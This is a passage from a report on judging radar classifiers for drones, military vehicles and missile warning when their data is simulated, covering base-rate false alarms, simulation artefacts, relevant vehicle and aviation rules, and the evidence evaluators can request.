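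Smaller drops in recognition rate take far more flights to detect. In the urban study, networks recognised 94.0% of large drones after training on measured data and 85.4% after training on the best simulation. If each flight counts as one trial, a test needs about 100 flights to have a 5% risk of failing a network with the higher rate and a 10% risk of passing one with the lower rate. The urban test set had 38 flights of large drones.

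### One drone among a thousand birds

The urban test set contained equal numbers of bird and drone images, but birds are far more common than drones around an airport. If the radar collects 1,000 bird samples for every drone sample, the network trained on measured data, with a bird recall of 90.5%, would raise 95 false alarms among the 1,000 birds. Its drone recall of 88.0% would give an average of 0.88 correct detections per drone sample. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be a drone.

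The network trained on the best simulation has a bird recall of 93.0% and raises only 70 false alarms, but it misses 19.9% of drones instead of 12.0%. The table compares these networks with the one trained on fixed rotor speeds and with a program that never reports a drone.

| Classifier | Accuracy, equal numbers | Accuracy, 1,000 birds per drone | False alarms per 1,000 birds | Drones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
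| Trained on measured data | 89.7% | 90.5% | 95 | 12.0% |
| Trained on best simulation | 86.6% | 93.0% | 70 | 19.9% |
| Trained on fixed rotor speeds | 84.4% | 94.5% | 55 | 25.7% |
| Never reports a drone | 50.0% | 99.9% | 0 | 100% |

With equal numbers of birds and drones, the network trained on measured data has the highest accuracy. With 1,000 birds per drone, the ranking reverses, and the program that never reports a drone has the highest accuracy. At that ratio, overall accuracy is almost the same as bird recall because drones make up only about a thousandth of the samples.

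The lower false-alarm count does not show that simulated training data make a better classifier. An evaluator could raise the decision threshold of the network trained on measured data until it also gave 70 false alarms. If its scores are normally distributed, as the earlier estimate for this study assumed, it would still recognise about 84% of drones, compared with 80.1% for the network trained with simulated data. Comparing drone recall at the same number of false alarms removes the effect of each developer's choice of threshold.

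The assumed ratio of 1,000 to 1 is an illustration, but real radars do track very large numbers of other objects. Ahmad and colleagues recorded for 24 hours at each of six sites in Britain and France, using a radar that covers a quarter circle out to 7.5 km. It formed an average of between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour, nearly all of them birds, vehicles and other non-drone objects. If the network trained on measured data classified each track once, with the same false alarm rate as it had on birds, it would raise between 620 and 1,060 false alarms an hour.

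Systems built for this job do much better, partly because they also use an object's flight path and combine evidence over time. Ahmad and colleagues tested an experimental classifier in 25 drone trials with more than 55,000 tracks. It was 97% accurate and averaged 3.4 false alarms an hour, or about 80 a day, although only about 0.03% of tracks caused one. Some users ask for no more than one false alarm a day, which Ahmad and colleagues consider unachievable with radar alone in mixed urban and rural areas.

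Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires a simulator less than any other part of the evaluation. Ordinary traffic and birds pass the radar all day, so an evaluator can leave it running and investigate each alarm. Three days without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the average rate is below one a day at that site in that season. Drone recall is harder to measure because someone has to fly the drones.

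### Missile early warning

Early-warning radars can record missile tests and space launches, but no radar has recorded a large nuclear attack. Developers and evaluators of a classifier for such an attack would have to simulate it, which requires assumptions about how the enemy would use decoys.

Missile-warning systems have raised false alarms. In October 1960, a new US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. In November 1979, data from a test scenario entered the live computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a mass attack, according to a 1981 report by the US General Accounting Office.

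Because attacks are so rare, even a very reliable system would produce mostly false warnings. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects every attack but raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days. The probability that a warning is real is then only about 9%. Demonstrating that false-alarm rate with 95% confidence would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. A simulator could generate 30,000 days without an attack overnight, but a classifier could pass on all of them and still raise a false alarm when the Moon rises if the simulation left out the Moon.

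### Rules for vehicles and aircraft

The most detailed public rules on simulated evidence concern road vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

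The regulations require virtual, track and real-world testing, and manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion global technical regulation also requires a safety management system, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after deployment.

A manufacturer could expose a generation artefact by running the same situations in simulated and physical tests and comparing the radar classifier's outputs for each class. A test of the whole vehicle might not reveal the artefact, because a camera may recognise a pedestrian whom the radar classifier has missed. The artefact would then matter only in fog or darkness, when the vehicle depends more on radar.

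UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024, has an annex setting out principles for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain, the linked software that runs a simulated test. The European Union has its own criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains in automated driving. Whether such an assessment catches an artefact depends on what the assessor compares, because two radar images can match closely on average and still differ in a faint texture that a network has learned. Comparing the trained classifier's errors on simulated and measured versions of the same scene would be a much more sensitive check.

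In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Highways News reports that the scheme can support evidence submitted under Regulation 185. However, it excludes the validation of individual simulation models (ISO, 2026), so finding a fault in one, such as a trace that a radar simulator leaves on every pedestrian, would require another method.

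Two other ISO documents apply to the design of the system. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate, and developers following it search for the conditions that trigger them. A classifier that relies on an artefact fits this description because the software works as designed and a real radar echo triggers the hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to AI in road vehicles and includes safety requirements for datasets. A developer could use it to require the same share of synthetic data in every class, but would first have to recognise unequal shares as a hazard.

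Aviation rules are at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, this is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

The part of the AI Act behind the proposal requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and requires developers to consider where the data came from. Simulated drones that all share an artificial background are not representative in this respect, but a developer who checks only the range of drone types, speeds and weather could easily conclude that they are.

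### Defence testing

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military purposes. US law requires major weapons programmes to complete an operational test before full production, but they don't have to pass it. An assessment based only on modelling or simulation doesn't count as an operational test. A field test with real targets could expose a classifier's reliance on an artefact if it includes the classes that the developer simulated, but it usually can't include an enemy's newest tank or missile.

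The US Department of Defense has a procedure for approving simulations. Verification checks that the software correctly implements the intended model. Validation checks that the model matches the real world well enough for its intended use, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that use.

Approving a simulator only for an intended use is useful because the same flaw can affect one task more than another. A simulator with unnaturally smooth clutter may be adequate for predicting the range at which a radar detects a vehicle, since that range depends mainly on the strength of the echo. The same clutter could give a classifier a shortcut. An evaluator should therefore not accept a simulator's approval for range prediction as evidence that its images are suitable for training or testing a classifier.

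### What simulated tests can contribute

The best argument for simulated tests is that they can cover many viewing angles and vehicle configurations. Camus and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,160 views of each MSTAR vehicle. An evaluator can use such a set to find the angles at which a classifier confuses two tanks, or remove a fuel drum from a simulated vehicle and see whether the classification changes. Measuring all these variations with real radar would take years.

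Simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes. If a classifier misses a simulated drone whenever one rotor slows down, the evaluator can test that condition in a few measured flights and find out whether the failure comes from the classifier or the simulator. A simulated success doesn't suggest a specific test, and it may come from an artefact in the simulated data.

There is also evidence that classifiers trained only on simulations can recognise real objects. Ahmad and colleagues show that a drone classifier trained entirely on synthetic data identified a DJI Inspire 2 reasonably well during a measured flight, as did two classifiers trained on measured data. However, this was only one flight, and the drone was an easy case because it was large and had visible rotor lines.

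Camus and colleagues mention a single-blind test on other vehicles and another radar. This test is more demanding than one on the public MSTAR images, because the team could not adjust its simulator or training method to suit images it had never seen. The team had been developing its method against the MSTAR images since at least 2022, and a method can become tailored to a test set that its developers use repeatedly.

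The networks also had no measured training images, so they could not have learned which patch of real ground belonged to which vehicle. A good score in such a test is strong evidence that a network has learned something about the vehicles themselves. Camus and colleagues say only that the results were similar to those on MSTAR, without giving the accuracy, the number of vehicles or how closely the vehicles resembled each other. The test therefore supports their general approach but does not establish an error rate for any particular system.

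Camus and colleagues argue that measured images are more useful for adjusting a simulator or validating a classifier than for training. This seems reasonable when measurements are scarce, but the same images can't be used for both adjustment and validation, because once a developer has used measurements of a tank to correct its 3D model, a test on those measurements is no longer blind.

### Where simulated tests mislead

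A simulated test leaves out whatever the simulator's makers did not know or could not model. For example, the rotor lines of White and colleagues' simulated drones never fade, so a test on these drones would overstate recall at long range.

The size of such errors is unknown until someone takes measurements. Networks trained on varied ground in Salsa scored 93.6% on simulated test images and 6 to 7 percentage points lower on measured ones. That gap is modest, but it was found for ten well-studied vehicles, using a simulator whose makers could compare its output with MSTAR. The gap could be much larger for a vehicle that nobody has measured.

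Making the simulated images more realistic with a generative model does not solve this problem. Camus and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, a GAN that made simulated images look more like measured ones failed on vehicle types missing from its training data. Developers of a classifier for an unmeasured vehicle, who most need this correction, therefore cannot get it.

### Evidence an evaluator should ask for

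The easiest evidence to collect is a record of where the data came from. For every class, it should give the number of measured and synthetic examples, the simulator, the 3D models and the backgrounds, separately for training, validation and testing. An evaluator can then see whether the source of an example predicts its class, and whether the test data has anything in common with the training data that real-world data would lack. The record should also break the numbers down by site and other conditions, because a class can be linked to a combination of source and setting even when every class has the same overall proportion of synthetic examples.

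The evaluator should next test the classifier on measured data that the developer has not seen. The evaluator should collect these data after the developer has finalized the classifier and its threshold, and should include every class that can be measured. The report should state the number of independent flights or vehicles as well as the number of images, and give an upper limit on the error rate. If earlier versions of the classifier were tested on the same data, the developer should say how many.

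Paired tests can show how far to trust the simulated results. An evaluator could fly new drones and simulate each flight from its recorded path and rotor speeds, as White and colleagues did. The classifier, without retraining, would then judge the measured and simulated versions of each flight. If it recognises the simulated drone much more often, the simulated scores are too high. If its answers for the two versions agree over many flights, the evaluator can put more trust in simulated results for similar drones and distances.

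For a drone detector, the evaluator also needs the number of false alarms per hour during ordinary operation and the drone recall at the same threshold. Ahmad and colleagues calculate their measures separately for each recording, because the average can be good even when one site has many false alarms. They also report recall by signal strength. Distant drones are hard to recognise, but detecting them gives the most warning. If a drone flying at 15 m/s is recognised 3.6 km from a runway approach, there are four minutes to act, compared with two minutes at 1.8 km.

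If a class has no measured examples, the developer can test the training process on a class that has them. For example, a developer who needs to recognise an unmeasured tank could withhold all the measured images of the T72, simulate the T72 from the same kind of incomplete information they have about the unmeasured tank, train the classifier on the simulated images, and test it on the withheld ones. Repeating this with several vehicles gives a range of likely losses in accuracy, although a developer may know much more about a T72 than about a secret vehicle. The developer could also remove the physical cue from simulated images of the unmeasured tank to check whether the classifier uses it at all.

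The operator should keep raw radar recordings after the system enters service. The radar that Ahmad and colleagues used has a digital twin, a software copy of its whole processing chain that can reprocess stored recordings. With such a system, an evaluator can test each new version of the classifier on every real drone the radar has recorded, including drone models that did not exist when the developer generated the training data.
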